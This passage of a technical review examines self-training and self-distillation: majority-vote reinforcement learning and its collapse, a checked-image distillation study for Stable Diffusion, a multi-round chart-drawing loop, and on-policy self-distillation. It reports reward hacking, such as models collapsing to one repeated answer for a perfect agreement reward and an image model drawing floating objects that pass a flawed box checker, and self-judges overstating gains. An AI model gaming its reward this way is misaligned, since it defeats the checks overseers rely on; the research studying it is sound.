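No source has tested what explains the rest, so the following explanations are hypotheses. The sampling settings are an obvious candidate, but low temperature can't be the whole explanation. According to Apple's theory, a training temperature below 1 reduces variety at forks. Yet Apple's Llama model gained 3.5 points on v6 after training on samples at temperature 0.8, though with a tighter top-p of 0.8. Lee and Liang's settings also did no harm in mathematics or science, where training on unfiltered answers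 improved the model.

Repetition may matter more. Lee and Liang's recipe ran for up to 4,000 steps in every subject, with 64 answers per step, although the programming set was by far the smallest. That is about 28 passes over the questions in programming, 10 in science and 5 in mathematics, and unfiltered training hurt only in programming. Apple made about eight passes with the instruct model and one with the thinking model, at a quarter of Lee and Liang's learning rate. Filtered code improved the model despite at least as much repetition, so if repetition caused the harm, it must have been the repetition of wrong answers.

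The questions are another possible explanation. Lee and Liang's programming set included code-golf problems, which ask for the shortest possible program, and learning to write that way is little use on LiveCodeBench. Resampling their answers with Apple's settings and changing nothing else would test the first explanation, and a shorter run at a lower learning rate would test the second.

### When the judge is also the learner

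In Self-Verified Distillation, the original model finishes all its checking before the student's training begins. Lee and Liang ran one round, so the student never judged its own training data. In a popular family of reinforcement-learning methods, the model being trained judges its own data at every step. It answers each question several times and takes the most common answer as the label. Answers that match the label get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. The updated model then generates the answers that determine the next labels.

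At first this works surprisingly well. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way on three sets of mathematics problems. The model's accuracy on contests outside the training set peaked at about double its starting level. On two of the training sets, the model did essentially as well as it did when trained with true answers. On the third, DAPO, a collection of about 17,000 harder problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while training with true answers kept improving the model.

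The reward rose sharply as accuracy fell. The collapsed model wrote a string of near-random tokens and then gave almost the same final answer to every problem. This earns a perfect reward, since identical answers always agree. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports a particularly clear case from another majority-voting experiment, in which the model's reasoning steps were correct but it put "0" in the answer box.

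He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, give the mathematics for a single question. Let p be the probability of the majority answer, and let β set how strongly training holds the model to its previous version. If each update ran to completion, the new probability would be

p′ = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

The odds of the majority answer grow by the same factor with every update, whether or not it is right. With β = 1, a wrong answer that starts at 40% goes to 64%, 83% and 93%. If the right answer starts at 30%, it falls to 18%, 8% and 3%. Real updates stop partway, but they push in the same direction. An external verifier would instead multiply the odds of right answers, even when they are not the most popular. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the share of wrong majorities rises sharply with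 question difficulty.

Rewarding confidence instead of agreement also fails, in ways that depend on the formula. He et al. compared majority voting with four confidence rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. One reward was the probability of the whole answer. Every extra token lowers that probability, so the model learned to write very short answers. Two others rewarded low average uncertainty per token, and the model learned to repeat itself because repeated text is easy to predict. The model declined more slowly with majority voting and the fourth confidence reward, self-certainty. Tuning delayed the collapse, but even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 steps.

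One exception is Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which stayed stable under majority voting on mathematics in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), although it collapsed when the reward was self-certainty. He et al. found that models that collapsed later also gained more from training on true answers. Both findings suggest that a self-assigned reward remains useful longest in a model whose confident answers are already mostly right.

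### Why wrong votes help at first and hurt later

The single-question formula can't explain every gain. When He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems for which nearly all the majority votes were wrong, its scores on two other contests still rose.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, trace this to the way updates combine. All questions in a batch change the same weights, and with 64 to 128 questions, each one accounts for less than 1% of the change in its own answers. The right votes push the weights in a shared direction, while the wrong votes push in scattered directions and largely cancel out. On 82% of the 76 questions with a wrong majority, the combined update still moved the model towards the right answer. Randomly flipping 30% of the true labels left the direction of the update intact, but flipping the same share by a common rule, based on the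 length of the answers, ruined it. Whether the errors have something in common therefore matters more than how many there are. Wilson and colleagues found this cancellation at every checkpoint they examined, yet the model trained on true answers still finished ahead.

The same sharing of weights can also cause the collapse. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, analysed a simplified model in which many problems share parameters. With enough problems, a small push towards the same answer everywhere is amplified for as long as the model is unsure of its answers. In a small language model, removing the shared direction from training prevented collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. He et al. saw a similar threshold in practice. Over 600 steps, training was stable on 128 problems or fewer but collapsed on 512 or more.

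This makes short training on a small set of problems fairly safe. For longer training, some of the signal probably has to come from somewhere other than the current model's votes. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports that obtaining true labels for some of the questions where the vote was wrong greatly reduced collapse. Co-rewarding also stabilised training, by labelling each question with the model's answers to a rephrased version. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), other safeguards detect or discard unreliable votes, but the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

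Freezing the judge is simpler. Yue and Vance took votes only from the untrained model and used them to train models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". On new questions, these models scored within 0.2 points, on a 100-point scale, of models trained with an answer key. But the runs lasted only 120 steps, and training with the answer key did little better than taking a vote over 32 of the models' answers from before training.

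A model can also keep judging itself for longer when checking an answer is much easier than finding one. He et al. trained two small models on Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression equal to a target number, and had each model grade its own expressions. Around step 200, the grades became less accurate as the model found wrong expressions that its own check accepted. The grades then recovered, and the share of puzzles solved kept rising. Self-grading worked with only one of the two grading prompts they tried on the 1.7B base model, but with both on a version already trained to follow instructions.

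## Checked images against chosen prompts: a controlled image-generation study

Wang and colleagues tested the effects of better answers and better questions separately in image generation. They trained a model on checked and unchecked images for the same prompts, then kept the check and varied the prompts. The last two experiments can't show which matters more, because Apple used one set of questions and no filter, while Lee and Liang's filter changed both the questions and the answers.

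### The set-up

The student is Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open model that turns a text prompt into an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The teacher is the same model after the reinforcement learning that Liu, Liu and colleagues describe in *Flow-GRPO* (2025). For each prompt, the model generated 24 images, a program scored them, and training made the model more likely to produce images like those that scored above the group's average. The program came from GenEval, a benchmark with prompts such as "a photo of four giraffes". It finds the objects in an image and checks their number, colour and position. This training raised the model's GenEval score from 63% to 95%.

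Wang and colleagues then trained the student on 1,000 of the teacher's images, one per prompt. Each training step mixes an image y with random noise ε in a random proportion t:

z = (1 − t)·y + t·ε

The student takes z and the prompt as input and learns to predict ε − y, the direction from the image to the noise. This calculation uses no scores, so a check can affect the student only through the choice of images. Every run had 2,000 steps of eight images each, or 16 passes over the 1,000 images.

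The unchecked version pairs each prompt with the first image the teacher generated, while the checked version uses the first image that passed a GenEval-style program. The researchers call this program the box checker because it draws a box around each object and judges position by the centres of the boxes. The teacher generated up to 32 images per prompt, though eight were enough for 917 of the 1,000 prompts in the main pool.

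The main test, Confirm-1400, has 200 new prompts for each of seven tasks: placing one object below, above, to the left of or to the right of another, and drawing three, four or five objects. The vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B judges the images. Wang and colleagues fixed the prompts and the scoring code before they scored any student.

### What checking added

| Model | Confirm-1400 | GenEval | GenEval 2 | T2I-CompBench |
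|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 56.8 | 68.3 | 18.2 | 43.8 |
| Student, first draws | 84.8 | 88.0 | 22.3 | 58.8 |
| Student, checked images | 90.5 | 89.7 | 23.3 | 59.6 |
| Teacher, one draw | 85.4 | 93.1 | 24.5 | 61.7 |

On Confirm-1400, the student gained 33.7 points, 28.0 from copying unchecked images and 5.7 from checking. Copying alone brought the student roughly level with its teacher, and checking put it 5.1 points ahead. Checking helped in all eight training runs. It also helped in all eight runs on the pool the researchers had named in advance as their main one, where it added 4.6 points.

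Two of the seven tasks account for about four fifths of the student's lead over its teacher. The student scores 73.5 on five objects against the teacher's 55.8, and 87.3 on "below" against 77.5. On "above", "left of" and "right of", the two are within about a point of each other. The teacher's weakness at five objects probably comes from its training, since GenEval's counting prompts stop at four. In a separate test by Liu and colleagues, a model trained to draw two to four objects succeeded only 48% of the time when asked for five or six. Selection works well here because the teacher produces enough correct images to train the student, but also enough wrong ones that removing them makes a difference.

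One draw from a checked student scores about as well as the better of two teacher draws picked by the checker, but worse than the best of four. On a development set of 430 prompts, the student scored 91.4, compared with 91.1 for the best of two and 93.6 for the best of four. Training therefore saved the user about one draw per image.

### What choosing the prompts added

To find the student's weaknesses, Wang and colleagues had the base model generate three images for each candidate prompt, and three more if at least two were wrong. They counted a prompt as failed only if at least four of the six images were wrong and a second model, Gemini, confirmed the failure. The fine-targeted pool contains 502 failed prompts and 498 new ones with different objects, allocated in proportion to how often each kind of failure occurred. More than 200 of the pool's prompts specify five objects.

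All ten pools used checked images. The table shows six of them:

| Prompt pool | Confirm-1400 | Five objects | Lead of fine targeting (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine targeting | 90.5 | 73.5 | |
| Failed prompts only | 89.7 | 71.3 | 0.8 (0.2 to 1.5) |
| Random prompts | 89.5 | 69.0 | 1.1 (−0.1 to 2.2) |
| Failed prompts rewritten by a language model | 89.3 | 69.2 | 1.3 (0.2 to 2.4) |
| Prompts with hard-to-draw objects | 87.5 | 59.0 | 3.0 (1.1 to 5.0) |
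| Quotas for broad categories | 86.9 | 59.6 | 3.6 (1.8 to 5.5) |

Fine targeting clearly beat the two coarse methods, but its lead over random prompts could be zero. The coarse methods did worst on prompts for five objects. One spread its counting prompts over all numbers, and the other targeted difficult types of object, though the difficulty lay in the number.

The random pool is only partly random, though, because it has the same numbers of position, counting, colour and single-object prompts as the targeted pool, and that mix came from the student's failures. The 1.1 points therefore measure only what fine targeting adds once the mix of prompt types is right. Building the targeted pool from scratch took 27.4 GPU-hours, most of it spent finding failures, compared with 5.4 for the random pool.

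The number of prompts hardly mattered. Training on 125 targeted prompts gave a score of 91.1, at least as good as training on 1,000, although the student saw each image about 128 times. Zhou and colleagues found something similar with video games, where cutting the self-written training games from 67 to eight kept about half the gain. Targeted prompts scored 2.3 points higher than randomly selected ones at pool sizes of 125 and 250, but 0.3 points lower at 500.

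Wang and colleagues tested first draws in only two of the ten pools, both built around the student's failures, which limits the comparison between checking and prompt choice. If random prompts are easier for the teacher, its first draws for them will contain fewer errors and checking will add less than 5.7 points. Training a student on first draws for random prompts would complete the two-by-two table needed to separate the two effects.

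### Public tests and another teacher

The student trails its teacher on all three public benchmarks. On GenEval, the whole deficit comes from position, where the student scores 75.8 and the teacher 96.5, but on Confirm-1400 the student leads on position, 92.8 to 90.3. Both tests use the same four spatial relations, but GenEval applies the box rule that was used to reward the teacher during reinforcement learning, so Confirm-1400 is probably the fairer test of these two models. The student also scored higher when a second vision-language model, InternVL3.5, was used as the grader, though no human rated any of the images.

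GenEval 2 also reverses the ranking of the two data choices. Checking adds 1.04 points there, with an interval from −0.6 to 2.7, while fine targeting beats broad quotas by 2.25 points but random prompts by only 0.7. A bad choice of prompts can evidently lose more points than checking gains, but this doesn't show that careful targeting is worth more than checking. The same reversal on the original GenEval comes almost entirely from colour, because the quota pool had 24 colour prompts and the others had 185.

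Checking also helped when the student learned from a different teacher, but the student did not beat that teacher. With Qwen-Image, a model from a different family, checking raised the student's score from 78.4 to 83.9, still below the teacher's 86.1. When Qwen-Image generated images at twice the resolution and the researchers shrank them for training, checking raised the student's score from 85.2 to 87.6, while the teacher scored 91.5 at the higher resolution. In both cases, the student lost more by copying its teacher than it gained from checking.

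Output diversity also fell. A checked student's images for the same prompt were 79% as varied as the teacher's and 59% as varied as the base model's. This could limit a second round, since selection needs varied outputs. There is no diversity score for the first-draw student, so it is unclear whether checking contributed to the fall.

### Floating objects

The box checker treats "a cup on top of a table" as "a cup above a table". It compares the heights of the boxes but doesn't check whether the objects touch, so a cup hanging in mid-air passes. The teacher had trained against the same kind of rule and often drew floating objects. On Contact-200, a set of 200 prompts for one object resting on another, the base model scores 94.0 and the teacher 77.3.

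Liu and colleagues had reported very little reward hacking, which means getting high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward. Their evidence was general image quality and diversity, which don't test contact. Other automatic judges might have missed the problem too. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared clean images with visibly flawed ones, and none of the reward models it tested consistently penalised the flaws.

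*Checking the Checkers* (2026) distinguishes random verifier errors from systematic ones, which depend on some property of the answer. A model can learn to produce that property, but it can't learn to trigger a random error. Floating is a systematic error, and the teacher had learned it before distillation began.

To find out whether the student inherits it, Wang and colleagues replaced 119 of the 1,000 training prompts with "on top of" prompts. They varied two things: whether the images for those prompts came from the teacher or the base model, and which verifier chose them. One verifier was the box checker. The other, the split verifier, used the detector only to find both objects and asked Gemini whether one really rested on the other. The remaining 881 images were the same in all four training sets. Average scores on Contact-200 over three runs were:

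| Source of the 119 images | Box checker | Split verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 84.2 | 89.9 |
| Base model | 95.3 | 95.1 |

The better verifier added 5.7 points with the teacher's images and nothing with the base model's. This makes it unlikely that the judge simply gives higher scores to images chosen by another vision-language model. It also suggests that the box checker does harm only when the teacher makes the mistake that the checker misses. The Qwen-Image results support this. Qwen-Image scores 99.0 on contact, and its student did slightly better with box-checked images than with first draws.

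Changing the source of the images helped more than changing the verifier. The student trained on the teacher's images still scored about five points below its counterpart trained on the base model's images, even when every "on top of" image had passed the contact check. Gemini too may have passed some images with floating objects, or the teacher's acceptable images may still place objects in a way that leads the student to generate floating ones.

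A dose study then varied the number of bad images directly. Starting from the 119 teacher images that had passed the split verifier, Wang and colleagues replaced some with floating images that the box checker had accepted:

| Floating images | Share of all training images | Contact-200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 89.9 |
| 33 | 3.3% | 84.1 |
| 65 | 6.5% | 81.8 |
| 98 | 9.8% | 76.1 |

The score fell at every step in all three runs, by 13.8 points in total. This agrees with the earlier experiment, in which Gemini judged 40 of the 119 box-checked teacher images to be floating and the student trained on them scored 84.2, close to the result for 33 bad images here.

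The student is less fragile than the 9.8% figure suggests, because the 98 images were 82% of those showing the relation under test. But a verifier with a low overall error rate can still ruin a particular skill if its errors are concentrated in examples of that skill. The same students' scores on Confirm-1400, which doesn't test contact, changed by at most a point.

A team that measured progress with the box checker would probably have noticed nothing. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) saw this happen in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, where they trained a language model on school mathematics, using a stronger model's corrections to answers that a verifier had rejected. The verifier's estimate of the error rate in answers that reached users stayed near 3%, while the true rate varied from 14% to 32%. This was a single training run, but the gap is too large to be noise.

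Language models can inherit a teacher's mistakes almost exactly. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ErrOPD*, trained teachers to end a list one item early in about a fifth of their answers. Students that had almost never made this mistake made it 19% to 23% of the time after fine-tuning on the teachers' answers. In another form of distillation, the student writes the answers and the teacher scores every token. With one version of this method, students picked up almost none of the error in 42 training steps, although some acquired it with longer training.

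An obvious remedy is to choose a verifier unlike the teacher. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how much this helps when two models judge the same claims. Let p₁ and p₂ be the rates at which they accept false claims, and ρ the correlation between their errors. Then the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂))

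The split verifier probably worked because it checked for contact, rather than because Gemini comes from a different developer. Gorbett and colleagues found that the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, using one way of reading the models' internal activity. Shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the activity they rose slightly. If each model accepts 30% of false claims, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share that both accept from 16.6% to 14.5%. Halving both error rates instead reduces it to 6.8%.

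### How far this is self-distillation

The student starts as a copy of the teacher's base model, so the experiment fits the broad definition of self-distillation. But sharing a base model seems to matter little. Sana, a student with a different architecture, rose from 58.4 to 83.7 when trained on the same teacher's first samples and to 88.1 when trained on its checked images. Most of the original student's gain also came from copying the teacher, which had already been improved by reinforcement learning using a program's scores on about 50,000 prompts.

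Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026), in *Is It the Agent or the Retry?*, ran the strict version, in which Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium learned from its own images. The base model scored 67.8% on GenEval. Training on randomly chosen images raised this to 72.9%, and training on images that had passed GenEval's rules raised it to 73.3%. Comparing the two students prompt by prompt gives checking a gain of 0.6 points, with a standard error of 0.8. (Both students trained only on prompts with at least one passing image, so this measures the choice of images alone.)

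Xu and colleagues explain the small effect by the limits on how much a check can change the training data. If a share α of the images for a prompt passes, the distance between the distribution of passing images and the original distribution is −log α by a standard measure. At a pass rate of 90% the distance is only 0.1, so the student has little to learn. At 5% it is 3.0, but four attempts produce a passing image only 19% of the time. In their data, a fifth of the prompts had no passing image, and nearly half of the rest had four passing images out of four. Prompts with one or two passing images accounted for 77% of the possible gain from choosing the best of four but made up only 27% of the training set.

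Checking may still help in strict self-distillation, despite this result. The pass rates imply that roughly three quarters of the randomly chosen images were already correct. If Zhou and colleagues' near-linear relationship applied here, replacing the incorrect ones would add about 1.7 points, which is within two standard errors of the measured 0.6. A larger test, or more attempts on hard prompts, might well show a gain.

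Even so, fine-tuning captured little of the gain available from checking. Picking the best of the untrained model's four images with GenEval's own scoring program gave 86.0%, far above either student's score. Liu and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the best image from each group improved the model much less than reinforcement learning did. *UniEvo-VL* (2026) reports no improvement from fine-tuning an image model on its own corrected and accepted images.

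## Three rounds with program-checked data: a chart-drawing model

The main experiments so far each stopped after one round of fine-tuning. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in Unified Multimodal Models*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran three rounds on a model that draws charts. (They are not the group behind the Stable Diffusion study.) They also trained several control models, so we can separate the sources of the gain.

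The model is BAGEL-7B-MoT, an open model that reads and produces both text and images. It has three roles: a painter that draws a chart from a written request, an inspector that answers questions about an image, and a coder that writes plotting programs. The painter has its own set of parameters for generating images. The inspector and the coder share a second set, for understanding, which the painter also uses to read requests.

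### One round, step by step

Every chart starts as a specification that lists everything the chart must contain, such as its type, title, labels, colours and values. A written request states these requirements in ordinary language, and a program turns them into questions that each check one requirement.

Each round begins with a diagnosis, in which the painter draws charts for 336 fixed requests, 48 for each of seven chart types, and the inspector answers the questions about each drawing. Software compares the answers with the specifications and calculates an error rate for every combination of chart type and feature, such as the number of data series or the length of the labels.

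Fixed rules use these error rates to plan the new training charts. They spread 20% of the charts evenly across the features and divide the rest in proportion to the error rates, with a cap to keep any one feature from dominating. If there were only two features, with error rates of 10% and 40%, the first would get 26% of the charts and the second 74%. The charts for a feature get harder once its measured accuracy reaches 80%, and easier again if its accuracy drops below 60%.

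The coder then writes two programs for each planned specification. The executor, which is ordinary software and is never trained, runs them and records what they draw. It checks the data, text, colours, axes, layout and legibility against the specification and keeps the first program that passes. An inspector's mistake can direct the budget to the wrong kind of chart, but it can't get a wrong chart accepted, because the executor makes that decision.

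Finally, all the model's parameters train together. The painter learns to produce the program's image from the written request, and the coder trains on its own programs that passed. The inspector also trains on wrong charts, which the software makes by changing one property of a specification, such as swapping two colours, and redrawing the chart. The software labels each question according to what the new image contains.

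### Dividing the gain after two rounds

Wang, Shi and colleagues built one of their two main tests, BasicChartBench, which has 840 charts and 52,169 questions. The other, StructT2IBench, comes from *Factuality Matters* by Zhuo, Han and colleagues (2025), who made its reference images by running drawing programs and used GPT-5 to write the questions. Wang, Shi and colleagues used only its charts. An outside model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, answers the questions by looking at the painter's image. It scores 98.3% on correct BasicChartBench charts, so the painter's errors account for nearly all the points lost on that test.

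The first control, continued training, gives the painter as many extra steps as two rounds but uses the starting model's original data. The second, called the fixed distribution, builds and checks new charts just as the loop does but ignores the diagnosis and spreads them evenly over chart types and features. The full loop adds targeting. Each bracket shows the gain over the row above:

| After two rounds | BasicChartBench | StructT2IBench |
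|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.6 | 11.0 |
| Continued training | 27.3 (+0.7) | 11.5 (+0.5) |
| Checked charts, spread evenly | 30.2 (+2.9) | 23.6 (+12.1) |
| Checked charts, targeted at failures | 30.8 (+0.6) | 25.3 (+1.7) |
| Total gain | +4.2 | +14.3 |

Checked charts account for 69% of the gain on the first benchmark and 85% on the second. Targeting accounts for about an eighth to a seventh of the gain.

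However, the share for checked charts also includes the effect of different training methods. Continued training updates only the painter, while the other two versions update all the parameters together and also train the inspector and coder. On StructT2IBench, training the two sets of parameters separately on the same first-round data produced a score of only 11.7, compared with 20.6 for the joint update. So 8.9 of the 9.6 points gained in the first round depended on the joint update. An earlier version of the paper, from October 2026, used separate updates throughout, and its score rose only from 11.0 to 11.9 in four rounds.

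A joint update lets errors in the images change how the model reads requests. StructT2IBench's requests are long and detailed, so reading them is probably a large part of the difficulty. The most useful missing control would be a joint update on the original data. If it scored close to 20, most of the 12.1 points would come from the training step. If it stayed near 11.5, the gain would depend on combining the new charts with the joint update.

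The table also doesn't show how much the checking contributes, because the starting model's original data already included charts drawn by programs, and no control was trained on programs that had failed the check. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (Heakl, Choi and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest estimate, for a model that learns to answer questions about images. The model first turns each image into a structured record. A program then writes a question from the record and computes its answer. Because errors in the record can make that answer wrong, the model checks each fact behind it against the image. Human raters found 94.4% of these answers correct, compared with 76.4% for majority voting. Removing the fact check lowered the trained model's average over ten benchmarks from 62.4 to 60.9, which erased nearly half of its 3.2-point gain.

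### What a fresh diagnosis adds

A third control tests whether each improved model prepares better training data for the next. It diagnoses only the starting model, uses the resulting plan in both rounds, and has the starting model write all the programs. Its first round is identical to the loop's, so any difference after the second round comes from the fresh diagnosis, the updated difficulty levels or the newer model writing the programs.

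After two rounds, the loop was very slightly behind this control on BasicChartBench and 1.2 points ahead on StructT2IBench. So of the 1.7 points gained from targeting on StructT2IBench, 0.5 came from the original diagnosis and 1.2 from renewing it. Renewing the diagnosis added nothing on BasicChartBench.

The differences between the loop and the fixed distribution are small enough that they could be noise. After one round, the loop led by 0.9 points on BasicChartBench and 0.2 on StructT2IBench. After two, it led by 0.6 and 1.7. Heakl and colleagues also found no benefit from updating their choice of questions. Selecting them by difficulty for the current model gave 62.3, and selecting them once with the original model gave 62.4.

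This is weak evidence for compounding, in which each improved model produces better training data, so gains don't shrink. It isn't strong evidence against compounding either, because the comparison covers a single renewal, and a model's weaknesses after one round are probably much like its original ones. Running the control for five or six rounds would be a much better test, because the old plan would have time to go out of date.

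### The gains by round

| | BasicChartBench | Gain | StructT2IBench | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 26.6 | | 11.0 | |
| Round 1 | 29.9 | +3.3 | 20.6 | +9.6 |
| Round 2 | 30.8 | +0.9 | 25.3 | +4.7 |
| Round 3 | 31.7 | +0.9 | 26.7 | +1.4 |

Whether the loop is approaching a plateau, where further rounds add little, depends on the benchmark. The last two gains are equal on BasicChartBench, while on StructT2IBench the gain halved and then fell by more than two thirds. Even the BasicChartBench results are consistent with very different later scores. The score would reach 38.0 by the tenth round if it kept rising by 0.9 points a round, but it would never pass 32.6 if the gain halved every round from now on.

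The drop in gains after the first round is clearer, and the diagnosis doesn't explain it, because gains also fell with the fixed distribution, from 2.4 to 1.2 points on BasicChartBench and from 9.4 to 3.2 on StructT2IBench. In the first round, the model probably learned some things it only has to learn once, such as the conventions of the new charts. A shortage of correct examples can't explain the slowdown, since programs can draw as many correct charts as needed and the painter still scores far below the 98.3% that those charts score.

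The controls ran for only two rounds, so nobody can divide the third round's gain the same way. The paper includes a drawing from a fourth round but no fourth-round scores.

Heng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar loop for five rounds in *EVE*. Their model writes programs that edit images, then answers questions about which edit produced which image, and running the programs gives the correct answers. Its average score went from 66.48 to 67.46, 68.21, 68.43, 68.69 and 68.68. The gains shrank quickly over the first three rounds, the fourth was slightly larger than the third, and the fifth round added nothing. In Heakl and colleagues' three rounds, the third also added more than the second (0.43 points compared with 0.23), and they conclude that the curve has not flattened. In *EVE*, progress stopped right after the round with the larger gain.

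### A more lenient inspector

Over the three rounds, the inspector's score for the painter's drawings rose 11.5 points, from 41.5% to 53.0%, while the outside judge's score rose 5.3 points, from 38.9% to 44.2%. A team that relied on the inspector would have reported more than twice the gain that the outside judge measured.

On charts drawn by programs, though, the inspector's accuracy rose from 72.7% to 94.2% on a fixed set of questions and from 60.0% to 95.2% on questions about deliberate errors. The mismatch probably arose because its chart training used only program-drawn images. Two swapped colours in an otherwise perfect chart probably look little like an image generator's mistakes.

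For the October version, people checked the inspector's verdicts on 392 questions about the painter's own drawings. After three rounds, the inspector's wrong rejections had fallen from 10.6% to 3.8%, but it was no better at catching real errors. It accepted 34.1% of the requirements that the drawings had failed to meet, the same share as the original inspector.

This does limited harm to the targeting, because the budget depends mostly on how the painter's weaknesses are ranked, and in the same audit the inspector ranked them in nearly the same order as people did. The difficulty levels are affected more because they depend on fixed thresholds, and a lenient inspector can push a feature past 80% too early. The rules correct for an inspector that is too strict by measuring how often it rejects perfect charts and adding that rate back to the painter's score, but they don't subtract anything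 for the errors it misses.

A lenient judge is more dangerous when it also chooses the training data. *Keep or Roll Back?* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studied simulated robots that train on attempts a classifier has labelled successful. In one round, the classifier labelled 65 of 196 failed attempts successful.

### What the painter learned, and what the model lost

Most of the improvement on BasicChartBench has little to do with plotting data. The share of correct titles rose from 0.1% to 26.9%, of correct number formats from 16.3% to 42.4%, and of correct axis tick label formats from 75.9% to 95.9%. Questions about these three features make up 9% of the benchmark but account for about 43% of the additional correct answers.

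The largest category, with 28% of the questions, asks for the value that a bar, point or other mark represents. An answer counts as correct if it is within 5 units or 10% of the requested value. The painter's score here rose from 0.4% to 3.0%, although the judge reads 96.5% of these values correctly from perfect charts. The painter's charts are therefore still useless as a record of the data. Bars of random height would probably pass more than 3% of the time, so many failures may come from missing or unreadable labels that leave the judge unable to tell which bar to measure. The painter reproduces the full list of category names correctly only 5.5% of the time.

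The model also lost some general ability. Its score on MMMU, a broad test of understanding and reasoning about images, fell from 52.1% to 48.9%. The October version's score also fell, to 49.1% over four rounds, which suggests that neither chance nor the joint update explains the drop. Most of the training data concerned charts, so training may have weakened the model's other skills. Learning to read charts doesn't always lower MMMU scores. Heakl and colleagues' smallest model gained 7.9 points, but it was trained with reinforcement learning, and on photographs and diagrams as well as charts. They chose reinforcement learning partly because fine-tuning on text written by templates might pull a model away from its usual outputs.

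### Programs as the painter's teacher

Plotting software, not the painter, draws all the new training charts, following programs that the model writes as text. In the Stable Diffusion study by Wang, Liu and colleagues, by contrast, the teacher generated the checked images.

Filtering the painter's drawings would have produced almost no perfect charts. A BasicChartBench chart comes with 62 questions on average. Even if the painter got each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would draw a perfect chart only about once in 700 attempts, and it started at 26.6%. The generation-verification gap is therefore a poor guide to how far the painter can improve. With programs, the training charts can be perfect however badly the painter draws.

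The method transfers a skill to an image generator from plotting software that already has it, and it can't teach anything that the researchers haven't worked out how to specify and check. They wrote the list of features, the difficulty levels and the checks. Because a specification fixes a chart's content, an ordinary script with no language model could probably have drawn much the same training set. Heakl and colleagues tried a comparable swap, and fixed templates beat programs written by the model, 62.4 to 61.4, mainly because 15% of the model's questions didn't match the program that computed the answer.

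Only the coder trains on its own filtered outputs, as in ordinary self-distillation, and it gained very little. On 232 plotting requests, 65.5% of its programs ran without an error at the start and 66.0% after three rounds. It did much better on the loop's own specifications. In the October version, it wrote at least one correct program for 48.9% of them in the first round and 95.2% in the second, with little change after that.

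## When the teacher copy sees the answer or feedback

In the chart loop, plotting software supplied correct images that the model could not have drawn. Many methods published in 2026 instead get better training targets from the model itself by adding useful information to its prompt. The teacher is a copy of the student whose prompt includes a reference solution, the result of a program's check, or the student's own failed attempt.

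### On-policy self-distillation

*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic method and calls it on-policy self-distillation. "On-policy" means that the student trains on text it wrote itself. The student receives a mathematics problem and writes an answer. The teacher receives the same problem, a reference solution and an instruction to solve the problem in its own way. Without writing its own answer, the teacher processes the student's and, at each position, assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

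For an answer of N tokens, the loss is

loss = (1/N) · Σₙ D(Tₙ ‖ Sₙ)

Here Sₙ is the student's distribution for the nth token, given the problem and the answer so far. Tₙ is the teacher's, given the reference solution as well. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are by summing over every possible token v:

D(T ‖ S) = Σᵥ T(v) · log(T(v) / S(v))

Suppose the problem is to differentiate 3x² + 2x − 5, and the student has written "f′(x) =". It assigns 60% probability to "6x" (treated as one token), 30% to "3x" and 10% to a third option. The teacher, with the solution in its prompt, assigns them 95%, 2% and 3%. The divergence is 0.35, and reducing it makes the student more likely to write "6x". The student learns from this position even if it drew "3x" and got the final answer wrong, whereas a filter would have discarded the whole answer. Where the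 two copies agree, the divergence is zero and nothing changes.

The teacher's advantage comes from its prompt. Both copies start with the same weights, so without the reference solution they would give the same probabilities and the loss would be zero. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a solution helps. On 100 hard problems, a 7-billion-parameter model was right 30% of the time without one and 98% with one. Training is meant to move this advantage into the weights, but new problems come without solutions, so only what carries over to them counts as a gain. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the information also came from outside the model, because a stronger model had written the reference solutions.

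Their scores, averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, were:

| Model | Untrained | Fine-tuned on the solutions | Reinforcement learning | On-policy self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1 | 35.8 | 37.7 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2 | 58.6 | 62.7 | 63.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8 | 59.8 | 64.0 | 64.8 |

Fine-tuning directly on the solutions made every model worse, so it matters how the information reaches the student. But besides showing the teacher copy the solution, Zhao and colleagues turned Qwen3's thinking mode on for the teacher and off for the student. Some of the gain may come from that difference, and testing a thinking teacher without the solution would show how much. The scores are also from the best checkpoint in the first 100 steps. On AIME 2025, the smallest model's score rose from 36.7% to 43.9% after 50 steps, then fell to 41.1% after 100.

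### From a verdict to a correction

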